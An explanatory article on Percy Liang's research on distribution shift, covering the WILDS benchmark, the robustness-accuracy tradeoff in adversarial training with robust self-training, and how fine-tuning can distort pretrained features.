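# Percy Liang's research on distribution shift: WILDS, the robustness-accuracy tradeoff and fine-tuning

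## What is distribution shift, and why did Percy Liang study it?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine learning model and the data on which it is later used or tested. For example, a model can learn to identify which patches of a microscope scan of stained lymph node tissue contain tumor. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained such a model on scans from some hospitals and tested it on scans from another. The model was right on 93.2% of new patches from the hospitals that had supplied the training data, but on only 70.3% from the unfamiliar hospital, in a test where half the patches contained tumor and guessing would score 50%. The standard deviations across training runs were 5.2 and 6.4 points, respectively, both less than a third of the gap. Earlier work on similar images suggests that staining is the main source of variation, since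 laboratories prepare their slides differently.

Percy Liang, a professor of computer science at Stanford University, studied failures like this one for years. Between 2020 and 2022, he and his co-authors published three influential papers about them. One is about the accuracy a model can lose when it is trained to withstand attacks, another is about the accuracy models lose in real applications, and the third is about the damage that a common way of adapting large models can do.

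### Basic terms

A *domain* is a group of data points with a common origin. In the tumor data each hospital is a domain; elsewhere the domain may be one wildlife camera, one country or one writer of product reviews. Koh and colleagues use domains to write distribution shift down exactly. Let $P_d$ be the distribution of data in domain $d$, that is, how often each kind of input and label turns up there. The training data are then a mixture,

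$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_{d} q_d^{\text{train}} P_d ,$$

where $q_d^{\text{train}}$ is the share that comes from domain $d$. The test data are a mixture of the same form with different shares, $q_d^{\text{test}}$. In this picture the domains themselves stay as they are and only the proportions move. A hospital that supplied no training slides has a share of zero in training and a positive share in the test. A milder case would be a group of users who wrote 2% of the comments in a training set and for whom the model should nevertheless work as well as for anyone else.

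Test data from the same source as the training data are *in-distribution* (ID), and test data from a different source are *out-of-distribution* (OOD). ID test data are still new to the model. For example, the detector scored 93.2% on patches that weren't used in its training but came from the same hospitals as the training data.

*Standard training*, also called empirical risk minimization (ERM), means choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training set:

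$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big).$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_i$ is an input such as a patch of tissue, $y_i$ is its correct label, and $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the prediction gets worse. If one hospital supplied nine tenths of the patches, its patches make up nine tenths of the weight in the average, so a model can reach a low average error while doing badly on the remaining tenth. The sum also includes no patches from hospitals outside the training set.

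Another difficulty is that the training data rarely determine a single model. Infinitely many straight lines pass through any one point, for example, and they differ everywhere else. Similarly, an *overparameterized* model has enough adjustable numbers, or parameters, to fit its training data in many different ways. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that modern neural networks can fit even randomly labeled data perfectly. How such a network handles unfamiliar inputs therefore depends on which of the many possible fits the training procedure favors. Researchers call the procedure's tendency to favor some fits over others its inductive bias.

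Most models today do not start from nothing. In *pretraining*, developers first train a network on a large general dataset and only afterwards adapt it to the task they care about. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, cite the example of ResNet-50, a widely used image network. Pretraining on unlabeled pictures from the ImageNet collection raises its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from 94% to 98%. The gain comes from the network's *features*, the list of numbers into which it converts each input. One number might be high for pictures with fur and another for pictures with wheels. The *head*, the last linear layer, turns these numbers into a prediction by weighting and adding them, so that fur counts toward "dog" and against "truck". In symbols,

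$$f(x) = v^\top g_B(x),$$

where $g_B$ is the part of the network that computes the features, $B$ its parameters, and $v$ the weights in the head.

*Fine-tuning* updates both $B$ and $v$ on data for the new task, while *linear probing* keeps $B$ fixed and trains only $v$. For a dog-and-truck classifier, linear probing would leave the pretrained fur and wheel detectors unchanged and learn only how much each should count, whereas fine-tuning would adjust the detectors too. Neither method solves the hospital problem. Kumar and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 that reaches 98% on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning gets 82% on STL, another collection of everyday photographs.

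### Liang's reasons

Liang's early case for this research was based on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute's *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness* describes a project with Liang as its primary investigator. The institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, recommended a $255,160 grant for the project. The grant was part of an AI safety program that Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project funded.

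The proposal questioned the "tacit assumption that training and test conditions are similar", which fails, often silently, when users change their preferences or a sensor stops working. It identified three obstacles to safe deployment. First, algorithms fit the outputs they can observe, so a self-driving system might pass its validation tests but fail to capture the human values behind the desired behavior. Second, existing methods prepare for a single set of test conditions, so the same car could perform arbitrarily badly in a natural disaster. Third, most systems cannot detect when their assumptions have failed, so they keep making predictions.

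For the second obstacle the proposed remedy was minimax optimization. Instead of minimizing average error on one distribution, the researcher specifies a "safe" family of distributions $\mathcal{P}$ and looks for the model whose worst error anywhere in the family is smallest:

$$\min_f \; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big].$$

A model that does well by this measure has a guarantee for every distribution in the family, including ones that never occurred in training. The guarantee doesn't extend outside the family, so it won't cover the flood or the new stain if nobody thought to include them. For such cases, the third part of the proposal included tests that run while the system is in use, detect a broken assumption and trigger a fallback.

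Liang explained the motive most simply in an interview in Revathi Kumar's profile *AI Researcher Percy Liang* (2016, but evidently extended later by the institute, since the interview mentions events of late 2017). Average accuracy, he said, "is not a good interface for AI safety", and he asked: "what is one to do with an 80 percent reliable system?" Users cannot tell from that figure which fifth of the answers to distrust. Someone who asks how many painkillers to take is better off with "I don't know" than with a confident wrong answer. One of the early publications in the profile, a 2016 paper by Khani and colleagues, describes a system that either answers correctly or abstains. It achieved this on a standard set of questions about US geography, which it had to translate into logical forms. The guarantee of perfect precision held only under the paper's modeling assumptions.

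Liang's later account puts less emphasis on safety and more on benchmarks. In Imbue's *Percy Liang, Stanford* (2024), he recalled a suspicion that deep learning systems did very well on the standard tests but that "when you actually use them in real life, they would just fall apart". Systems that topped the leaderboards with superhuman scores failed outside their own domain, in both vision and language. The two accounts are compatible, and they probably differ partly because the first comes from a proposal to a safety funder and the second from memory about eight years later. Both criticize reliance on a single average score on familiar data.

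### Three kinds of deviation

By the time Liang gave his lecture *Surprises in the Quest for Robust Machine Learning* in the University of Toronto's 2020/21 series, he had three years of his group's results to report. He began the abstract by observing that standard training produces models that are accurate on average but "degrade dramatically" when the test distribution differs from the training distribution. He named three settings where this happens.

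Liang grouped three settings under distribution shift. In an adversarial attack, someone alters an input to make the model fail, for instance by changing the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. In the second setting, minority subpopulations, the data are of a familiar kind, but average performance hides the people for whom the model works worst. In the third, which he called "classic domain shift", the world changes, as when a model is used in a new hospital. Grouping these problems is something of a stretch, and the methods for dealing with them have been quite different. They are mathematically alike because in each, the error that matters is measured under a distribution other than the one on which training minimized error. Liang's stated aim was to find methods that are "provably robust" to all three.

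Liang stressed the surprising finding that collecting more data and building bigger models, the field's most dependable recipe for improving average accuracy, sometimes fails out of domain. More data can fail because extra slides from the same hospitals lengthen the sum in the standard training formula without adding a term for a new hospital. They may also tie the model more closely to the stains it already handles well. It is harder to see why bigger models can also do worse, and the answer depends on which of their many possible fits training selects. The argument about data no longer applies when the additional data is also more varied.

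Two tools had, by contrast, "reliably delivered promising results". The first was the analysis of linear regression, in which a prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. Such a model is too simple for a task like finding tumors, but researchers can solve it exactly and prove why a method helps or hurts, then check whether the same thing happens in a neural network. The second was unlabeled data, which cost far less than labeled data and can cover kinds of inputs that the labeled examples miss. His example was robust self-training, which uses a standard model's predictions on unlabeled inputs to help train a robust one.

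### GPT-3 and the change of direction

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could answer questions, translate and summarize, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word of a text. Liang told Imbue that it "blew my socks off". He said he could have kept breaking systems in all sorts of ways, but that was "not where the action is". He thought the action was in understanding the new models, using them and studying their effects on society. In 2021 he helped found Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. "Foundation model" is the center's name for a large pretrained model that serves as the base for many applications.

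Liang was more hesitant in an earlier conversation on the CS224U Podcast (*Podcast episode*, 2022). He described himself as a skeptic who came to the subject "with reluctance", after work that had shown models to be broken "in a deep way". He still held to the goal of 2016, but after years of work on adversarial examples he no longer expected to reach it by proof, and he was "very pessimistic" about completely robust guarantees for large models. He said that when developers correct one bad behavior, another appears, and he doubted that anyone could cover the vast range of possible inputs. When his host, the Stanford linguist Chris Potts, remarked that people are easy to fool too, Liang answered that computers are already more reliable than people in many ways, and that AI should meet the standard of computers.

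Liang continued to treat robustness as something to measure. The benchmark that his center was then preparing would score each model for robustness, bias, toxicity and efficiency as well as accuracy, on every task where that made sense. But robustness has receded as a research topic of its own. Stanford HAI's *Percy Liang*, a biography on the site of the university's institute for human-centered AI, lists robustness among the subjects he worked on "in the past". In April 2026 he gave an invited talk at the machine learning conference ICLR, *Marin* (2026), on a platform for developing foundation models entirely in the open, and the accompanying biography doesn't mention his robustness work. On his homepage, *Percy Liang*, he asks what foundation models make possible and how to build them from first principles. The closest topic there to his earlier work is how to weight multiple datasets,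 which is essentially a question about what the training distribution should be.

Distribution shift remains an open problem, though it is no longer Liang's focus. Sara Beery, a co-author of *WILDS*, told an MIT class in 2024 that out-of-distribution generalization is "one of the biggest open challenges for modern machine learning models". According to *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, large language models withstand mild shifts because their training data is broad, but can get abruptly worse when the text changes to another language or to dense jargon. Part of the survey's evidence comes from *WILDS*, whose text model, DistilBERT, is tiny by present standards, so it is weaker evidence about current systems. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that some shifts involve variables the text does not record, a problem that larger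 models alone may not solve. For example, two clinics might write identical notes about patients who differ in unrecorded ways. A correction based on the notes would miss the difference, so estimates of how well a model trained at the first clinic will do at the second would be too optimistic.

### The three papers

Raghunathan and colleagues explained how training on altered inputs can raise a model's error on ordinary ones, even when a perfect model for both exists, and how unlabeled data can eliminate this increase. In a 2021 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Koh and colleagues assembled ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice and found a substantial loss of accuracy on every one. Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning beats linear probing on familiar data but can do worse under large shifts because it distorts good pretrained features.

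Liang was a senior co-author of all three papers but not the lead author of any. His name comes last on each, where computer scientists usually put the head of the research group. Aditi Raghunathan and Sang Michael Xie contributed equally to the 2020 paper, written with Fanny Yang, John Duchi and Liang. Pang Wei Koh and Shiori Sagawa led *WILDS*, which had 23 authors and also drew on specialists who had collected the data in their own fields. Ananya Kumar led the 2022 fine-tuning paper, with Raghunathan, Robbie Jones, Tengyu Ma and Liang. The central results of the 2020 and 2022 papers come from linear models, the tool Liang had recommended in Toronto.

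## Why can training for robustness lower ordinary accuracy?

Training an image classifier to withstand attacks tends to make it less accurate on ordinary images. In experiments that Raghunathan and colleagues published in 2020, a network with standard training classified 95.2% of new CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The same kind of network got 87.3% right after adversarial training, the usual defense. The drop is surprising because adversarial training essentially adds altered images with correct labels, and adding correctly labeled data normally makes a model more accurate.

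### Standard and robust error

*Standard error* is a model's average error on unaltered inputs (statisticians use the term for something unrelated). *Robust error* is its average error when an attacker replaces each input with the worst alteration from a permitted set. In symbols,

$$L_{\text{std}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big], \qquad L_{\text{rob}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x' \in T(x)} \ell(f_\theta(x'), y)\Big],$$

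where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $T(x)$ for the permitted alterations of $x$. In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, $T(x)$ contains every picture that an attacker can make by changing each color value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Researchers write this limit as 8/255. Standard and robust accuracy are the corresponding shares of correct answers.

*Adversarial training* applies the minimax idea from Liang's early proposal to each training input. The algorithm searches for the alteration that most increases the current model's error, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the altered input, which keeps its correct label. It repeats the search as the model changes. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a popular view of this procedure as the "ultimate" form of data augmentation, the practice of enlarging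 a training set with altered copies. On that view, it should also improve standard accuracy.

### Explanations that blame the task

Tsipras and colleagues argued that robustness and ordinary accuracy can conflict because of the task itself. In their example, the label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature matches it 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, say 10,000, that are mostly noise but lean slightly toward the label, with an average lean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 1. Averaging them cancels most of the noise and gives the right label more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can reverse the lean, so the average usually gives the wrong label. That shift is too small to change the sign of the strong feature, but a classifier that uses only that feature is right just 95% of the time. They proved that in this task any classifier with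 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, no matter how much data it learns from.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into standard error plus "boundary error", the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that an attacker can push across its decision boundary. They illustrated the conflict with a line divided into intervals of alternating labels, each as wide as the distance an attacker can move an input. A perfect classifier has a standard error of 0% and a robust error of 100%, while one that always predicts "positive" has 50% on both. Their training method, TRADES, adds a penalty for predictions that change under attack. Developers can adjust the penalty's weight to choose how much accuracy to give up for robustness.

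No classifier in either example is both accurate and robust, so the tradeoff would persist even with infinite data. Raghunathan and colleagues objected that this isn't true of photographs, where the permitted alterations are meant to be too small for people to notice, so a person is already an accurate and robust classifier. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this objection, noting that people score below machines on some benchmarks, perhaps because the machines use brittle features that people ignore. They added that even where a perfect classifier exists, models may rely on such features and lose accuracy when robustness training stops them from doing so.

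The other objection came from experiments on CIFAR-10, where Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in standard error between adversarial and standard training shrank as the labeled training set grew. This suggests that the gap could eventually disappear. Tsipras and colleagues had observed something close to the opposite: adversarial training helped standard accuracy when examples were few, most clearly on handwritten digits, and hurt it when they were plentiful. Both observations may be right, since Min and colleagues proved in 2020 that, in a simplified setting with a weak attacker, the gap first grows with more data and then shrinks. The CIFAR-10 results alone are therefore only modest evidence about what would happen with infinite data. The stronger argument is a mathematical example in which adding correct data raises the error even though a perfect model exists.

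### How correct data can raise the error

The case is noiseless linear regression, where every label is exactly $y = x^\top \theta^\star$, so the true parameters $\theta^\star$ make no errors. Permitted alterations never change the true label. The model is overparameterized, and among the parameter vectors that fit the data perfectly, training finds the *minimum-norm solution*, the one whose squared parameters have the smallest sum. This preference for small parameters is the model's inductive bias.

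The standard error is

$$L_{\text{std}}(\theta) = (\theta - \theta^\star)^\top \Sigma\, (\theta - \theta^\star),$$

where $\Sigma$, the covariance of the inputs, determines how much a mistake in each direction matters. If test inputs vary widely in some direction, a wrong parameter there is costly.

This illustration uses made-up numbers and is based on a three-parameter example in the paper. The true parameters are $(1, 0, 1)$, and squared errors in the first two have test weights of 1 and 10. The only training point has input $(0, 0, 1)$ and label 1, which fixes the third parameter at 1 and leaves the others free. Standard training picks the minimum-norm solution, which sets the free parameters to zero and gives $(0, 0, 1)$. The first parameter is off by 1, so the test error is $1 \times 1^2 = 1$.

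We now add the altered point $(1, 1, 0)$ to the training data. The alteration is legitimate because the true label is still 1, but the standard model outputs 0 here, which an attacker could exploit. To fit this point, the first two parameters must sum to 1, and the smallest values that do so are $1/2$ each. The new solution is $(1/2, 1/2, 1)$, with an error of $1 \times (1/2)^2 + 10 \times (1/2)^2 = 2.75$. The model now gets the altered point right, but its standard error has nearly tripled. The extra point moved the first parameter closer to its true value and the second further away, and errors in the second count ten times as much.

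Theorem 1 in the paper covers the general case. Take the part of $\theta^\star$ that the original data leave undetermined, and split it into a piece $v$ that the extra data reveal and a piece $w$ that stays hidden. Fitting the extra data then lowers the standard error by

$$v^\top \Sigma v + 2\, w^\top \Sigma v.$$

The term $v^\top \Sigma v$ is the benefit of learning $v$ and is never negative. But $2\,w^\top \Sigma v$ can be negative, and if it outweighs the benefit, the error rises. In the example, $v = (1/2, 1/2, 0)$ and $w = (1/2, -1/2, 0)$. The first term is 2.75 and the second is $-4.5$, so the error rises by 1.75. The standard model had the second parameter right only because the two pieces it was missing, $v$ and $w$, canceled there. Learning $v$ alone left the error from $w$ in that parameter.

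The theorem also identifies cases in which extra data do no harm. If both test weights were 1, the error in the example would fall from 1 to 1/2, because the test would measure error in the same way that the model measures the size of the parameters it keeps small. If the data covered every direction, they would determine all the parameters and $w$ would be zero. In the example, adding the point $(1, 0, 0)$ as well would be enough. This fits the observation that the gap on CIFAR-10 shrinks with more data.

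Raghunathan and colleagues give a more visual example, in which a smooth curve has to follow a staircase. With a few training points, the curve is a straight line that captures the overall slope. Adding points just beside the originals, at the same height, forces the curve to be flat around each one. The smoothest curve through all the points strays far from the staircase where data are rare, so it fits the local detail but loses the overall shape.

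### Robust self-training

The analysis suggests a remedy: make the model robust, but keep it close to the standard model in the directions that matter for the test. Labels aren't needed to find those directions, since $\Sigma$ depends only on the inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues showed that an existing method, *robust self-training*, does this. Carmon and colleagues, a group that included Raghunathan, Duchi and Liang, were among those who had proposed it in 2019, as a way to improve robust accuracy. It has three steps:

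1. Train a standard model on the labeled data.
2. Use this model to label a large set of unlabeled inputs. Some of these "pseudo-labels" will be wrong.
3. Train a new model on both sets, penalizing its errors on the inputs as they are and on their worst alterations.

In the linear version, the new model must fit the labeled data exactly and give the same output for an input and all its permitted alterations. Among the models that qualify, the method chooses the one whose predictions on unlabeled data are closest to those of the standard solution $\hat\theta_{\text{std}}$, which means minimizing

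$$(\hat\theta_{\text{std}} - \theta)^\top \Sigma\, (\hat\theta_{\text{std}} - \theta).$$

Suppose that in the three-parameter example the point $(1, 1, 0)$ supplies the only invariance constraint. The first two parameters must still sum to 1, but the penalty for moving the second away from zero is now ten times the penalty for moving the first. The solution is $(10/11, 1/11, 1)$, and its error is $1/11$, compared with 1 for standard training.

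Theorem 2 guarantees that the standard error of robust self-training is never higher than that of the standard model, and that its robust error equals its standard error. The first guarantee holds because the method moves the standard solution to the nearest point that satisfies all the constraints, with distance measured by $\Sigma$. The true parameters also satisfy these constraints, so the move cannot take the solution farther from the true parameters.

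The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the labels contain no noise, the true function is linear, and unlabeled data is effectively unlimited, so that $\Sigma$ is known exactly. It is also about altered copies of familiar inputs, so whether unlabeled data helps with real-world shifts, such as a new hospital, needs to be tested separately.

### The CIFAR-10 results of 2020

Raghunathan and colleagues then tried the method on neural networks, using 500,000 unlabeled images from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection. All the networks in this table had the same architecture, and the attack was a 20-step search for the worst alteration within 8/255.

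| Training method | Unlabeled images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | no | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | no | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | no | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Standard self-training | yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with adversarial training | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Self-training improved both ordinary and robust accuracy for both defenses, but it did not eliminate the tradeoff. Ordinary accuracy reached 91.8%, compared with 95.2% for standard training, which narrowed the gap from 7.9 points to 3.4. The gap is 4.6 points compared with standard self-training, which is arguably the fairer comparison because it used the same unlabeled images.

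The results came closer to the theorem when the alterations were smaller. Robust self-training then had lower standard error than standard training at every training-set size. It also helped with rotations and shifts of the image, for which robust training does not hurt standard accuracy. In that case, standard accuracy was 94.6% with standard training, 95.0% with robust training and 95.8% with robust self-training. The paper does not settle whether enough unlabeled data would remove the tradeoff completely.

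### A second argument that the tradeoff is not inherent

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reached a similar conclusion by measuring how far apart images from different classes are. On a scale where color values run from 0 to 1, the usual CIFAR-10 attack changes each value by at most 0.031. The two closest training images from different classes differ by 0.212 in at least one value, so attacks on them cannot produce the same picture. They proved that whenever classes are separated like this, a classifier exists that is both perfectly accurate and robust. This result does not apply to the stripes of Zhang and colleagues, which have no such separation.

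This proof does not show how to find the classifier from a limited training set, and Yang and colleagues blamed current training methods for failing to find it. In their experiments, an adversarially trained network got 99.8% of its CIFAR-10 training images right but only 83.5% of the test images. On attacked images, the gap between training and test accuracy was 50 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed these gaps. With one setting of TRADES, dropout raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% but standard accuracy only from 84.5% to 84.7%.

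Yang and colleagues also reported that robust self-training did not close the gap, but they used a version with only labeled data. Theorem 2 depends on unlabeled data, so this is a weak test of the theory. Otherwise, the two papers complement each other. A good classifier exists for these images, and Raghunathan and colleagues explain why training on finite data can fail to find it.

### Has extra data closed the gap?

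More recent models are much better on both measures. The best pair of CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 appears to be in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues. Their largest network, trained with 50 million synthetic images, reached 95.76% standard accuracy and 74.97% robust accuracy against AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that has become the usual test. The top model on the public leaderboard RobustBench, by Bartoldson and colleagues, was trained with 300 million synthetic images and has 93.68% and 73.71% on the same measures. It was still in first place according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026).

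Comparisons with the 2020 results need care because AutoAttack is a stronger attack than the 20-step search. RobustBench, which uses AutoAttack, lists the 2019 self-training model of Carmon and colleagues at 89.69% standard accuracy and 59.53% robust accuracy. Robust self-training with TRADES, in the table above, has almost the same standard accuracy, but its robust accuracy of 63.1% was measured with the weaker attack.

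Extra data account for much of the progress. When Wu and colleagues trained a smaller network on the original CIFAR-10 images alone, it had 77.2% standard accuracy and 56.9% robust accuracy under a 40-step attack. When synthetic images made up nine tenths of the training mix, the figures were 94.4% and 73.8%. Both rose, as expected from the 2020 analysis. Part of the gain is probably unrelated to the tradeoff, though, because networks of this type need a lot of data for any kind of training. Better training methods can also raise both figures, as *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports in a comparison with plain adversarial training.

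The gap has not closed. Wu and colleagues' 95.76% is slightly above what standard training achieved in the 2020 experiments, but standard training has also improved. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) puts the best standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 99.5%, 3.7 points higher. Some of that difference is due to architecture. Bunzel compared 41 robust models at 8/255 with standard results for exactly the same architectures, and the robust models trailed by an average of 7.9 points. These robust models date from 2024 or earlier, and many are well behind the leaders.

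More data alone may not make networks fully robust. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) extrapolated from networks of different sizes and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. They also showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too. The study was small, but they explain the limit by pointing out that some alterations within 8/255 change a picture so much that it no longer matches its original label. This weakens the claim that people are both accurate and robust, at least on this benchmark. The theory of Raghunathan and colleagues assumes that alterations preserve the true label, which at 8/255 is true for most images but not all.

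## How much accuracy do models lose under real-world shifts?

On nine of the ten WILDS datasets, standard models score between 7 and 36 points lower out of distribution than in distribution. Performance on the tenth is measured as a correlation, which falls from 0.60 to 0.45. Koh and colleagues built the benchmark because most research on distribution shift had used artificial changes, such as recolored digits or cartoons in place of photographs. Robustness to one kind of shift does not always carry over to another. One method that made models more robust on a standard image dataset consistently made them less robust on satellite images.

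### How WILDS was built

Each dataset had to meet three criteria. First, the shift had to make standard models perform much worse. Second, the split between training and test data had to reflect a real use, which the team judged with specialists in each field. Third, the training data had to offer "leverage", meaning information a method could use to learn to handle the shift, because no model can handle arbitrary changes. This is usually data from many domains, with each example labeled by domain. For instance, a model trained on slides from three hospitals could learn to ignore differences in staining.

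The datasets cover two settings. In *domain generalization*, the training and test domains do not overlap, and the usual goal is high average accuracy on the test domains. In *subpopulation shift*, the test domains all appear in training but in different proportions, and the usual goal is high accuracy on the domain where the model does worst. Four datasets combine the two. In FMoW (Functional Map of the World), for example, a model learns to classify land use from satellite images taken before 2013, then has to classify images from 2016 onward equally well in all five regions of the world.

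The tumor patches come from Camelyon17, a domain generalization dataset of about 450,000 patches from 50 slides and five Dutch hospitals. Three hospitals supply the training data, the fourth is used to choose settings such as the learning rate, and the fifth is used for the final test. The team picked the fifth because its patches looked the most different. Accuracy was 84.9% at the fourth hospital but only 70.3% at the fifth. The fourth hospital's figure is somewhat inflated, because the team stopped training when accuracy there peaked. Even so, the loss at a typical new hospital may well be smaller than the 22.9-point drop from the training hospitals to the fifth.

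iWildCam contains 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps, which are fixed cameras that heat or motion sets off. The model has to identify 182 animal species in pictures from cameras that were absent from training. Each camera has its own background, lighting and mix of animals, so a model can learn that a particular clearing usually means deer. The metric is macro F1. For each species, the F1 score combines precision $p$, the share of the model's identifications that are right, with recall $r$, the share of the species' photographs that the model finds:

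$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p + r}.$$

Macro F1 averages scores over species, so a rare cat counts as much as a common deer. It falls from 47.0 on familiar cameras to 31.0 on new ones, whereas accuracy falls only from 75.7% to 71.6%. The larger drop in macro F1 suggests that the loss mostly affects rare species, which conservationists most need to monitor.

CivilComments is the only dataset with pure subpopulation shift. It has 448,000 comments on online articles, which crowdworkers rated as toxic or not. The comments are grouped by whom they mention: men, women, LGBTQ people, Christians, Muslims, other religions, Black people or White people. Splitting each of these eight groups into toxic and non-toxic comments gives 16 overlapping groups, and a model's score is its accuracy on the worst one. Standard training gives 92.2% accuracy on average but 56.0% on the worst group.

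| Dataset | Task (domains) | Metric | ID comparison | ID | OOD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | animal species (cameras) | macro F1 | train-to-train | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Camelyon17 | tumor (hospitals) | accuracy | train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| RxRx1 | genetic treatment of cells (lab batches) | accuracy | mixed-to-test | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | activity of molecules (structural families) | average precision | random split | 34.4 | 27.2 | 7.2 |
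| GlobalWheat | finding wheat heads (field sessions) | mean accuracy over sessions | mixed-to-test | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
| CivilComments | toxicity (groups mentioned) | worst-group accuracy | average | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
| FMoW | land use (years, regions) | worst-region accuracy | mixed-to-test | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| PovertyMap | wealth from satellite images (countries, urban or rural) | lower of urban and rural correlations | mixed-to-test | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
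| Amazon | star ratings (reviewers) | accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | average | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 |
| Py150 | code completion (repositories) | accuracy on method and class names | train-to-train | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |

### Are the new domains simply harder?

A lower score on a new domain may reflect harder examples rather than the shift itself. In GlobalWheat, models train on images of European fields and are tested on images from North America and Australia. If the wheat there grows more densely, the heads are harder to tell apart, and a model might do badly even after training on those fields. The usual *train-to-train* comparison, which tests one model on unseen data from the training domains and then on the new domains, can't separate the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the images.

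The *mixed-to-test* comparison keeps the test images fixed and changes the training data. For GlobalWheat, Koh and colleagues moved half of the test images into the training set and removed the same number of original training images. They then tested a model trained on this mixture and one trained on the original set on the remaining half of the test images. The model trained on the mixture scored 63.3% and the other 49.6%, a gap of 13.7 points. The train-to-train gap was 25.9 points, so nearly half of the apparent loss probably came from harder test images.

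The same control reduced the gap on FMoW from 26.0 points to 16.3. On RxRx1 it widened the gap from 6.0 points to 9.9, because the ID test set contained slightly more of a cell type that is difficult for the model. The control may also understate the loss, since the second model has to fit two kinds of data at once.

The table gives a train-to-train result for Camelyon17, but the team also ran a small mixed-to-test experiment. Adding one of the test hospital's ten slides to the training data raised accuracy on the other nine from 71.0% to 82.9%. Results varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points, but a difference this large is good evidence that unfamiliarity with the test hospital's slides was a major cause of the errors.

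The other five datasets lack the comparison:

- **iWildCam and Py150.** The team assigned cameras and code repositories to the training and test sets at random, so the new ones should be about as hard as the old ones. This is convincing for Py150, which has 8,421 repositories. It is less so for iWildCam, where cameras are fewer and differ widely.
- **OGB-MolPCBA.** Each structural family in the test set has only one molecule, so there is nothing to move into training. The ID figure comes from splitting all the molecules at random.
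- **CivilComments and Amazon.** The groups are too small to train on separately, so the ID figure is simply the average over everyone.

The Amazon gap is the least informative of the ten. Each reviewer contributes only 75 test reviews, so the model's accuracy on some reviewers is low by chance. Koh and colleagues calculated that if the model were equally accurate for everybody, its accuracy on the reviewer at the 10th percentile would still be 65.4%, compared with the average of 71.9%. Chance therefore explains 6.5 of the 18.1 points. Testing on new reviewers instead of familiar ones lowers 10th-percentile accuracy by only 3.5 points. Some of the remaining gap may exist because some people's ratings are hard to predict from their reviews.

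Shifts can also compound each other. On satellite images from before 2013, the FMoW model was more accurate in Africa (69.1%) than in Europe, Asia or the Americas. On images from 2016 onward, its accuracy in Africa was 32.3%, while its average accuracy over all images had fallen only from 59.7% to 53.0%. Checking for regional gaps on the older images would have missed the drop in Africa, and so would checking average accuracy over time.

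### How common are such drops?

WILDS includes only datasets where distribution shift caused a large drop in performance, so it can't show how much accuracy models lose under real-world shifts in general. In a 2021 blog post, the Stanford AI Lab explained that the team had also examined data on driving, policing and computational biology, but left it out because the drops were small or had causes other than distribution shift.

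In the driving data, a model trained to recognize cars, pedestrians and other objects in New York scored 87.9% there and 86.9% in California. Another model, trained on both day and night scenes, did slightly better on night scenes alone than on the mixture. A model trained only on Amazon reviews up to 2013 was at most 1.1 points less accurate on later reviews than a model trained on reviews from those later years. Several other shifts in Amazon and Yelp reviews also had modest effects.

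In the policing data, the model performs worse on Black pedestrians than on white ones, but a distribution shift doesn't seem to be the cause. The data are records of New York's stop-and-frisk policy, and the task is to predict whether a pedestrian whom the police stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. With a threshold that finds 60% of all weapons, the model was right about 36.2% of the white pedestrians it flagged but only 13.5% of the Black pedestrians. If the model were just unfamiliar with Black pedestrians, training only on their stops should have helped, but the figure was then 13.1%. Black and Hispanic pedestrians were also well represented in the data, making up more than 90% of the stops. Koh and colleagues suspect that the records are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing.

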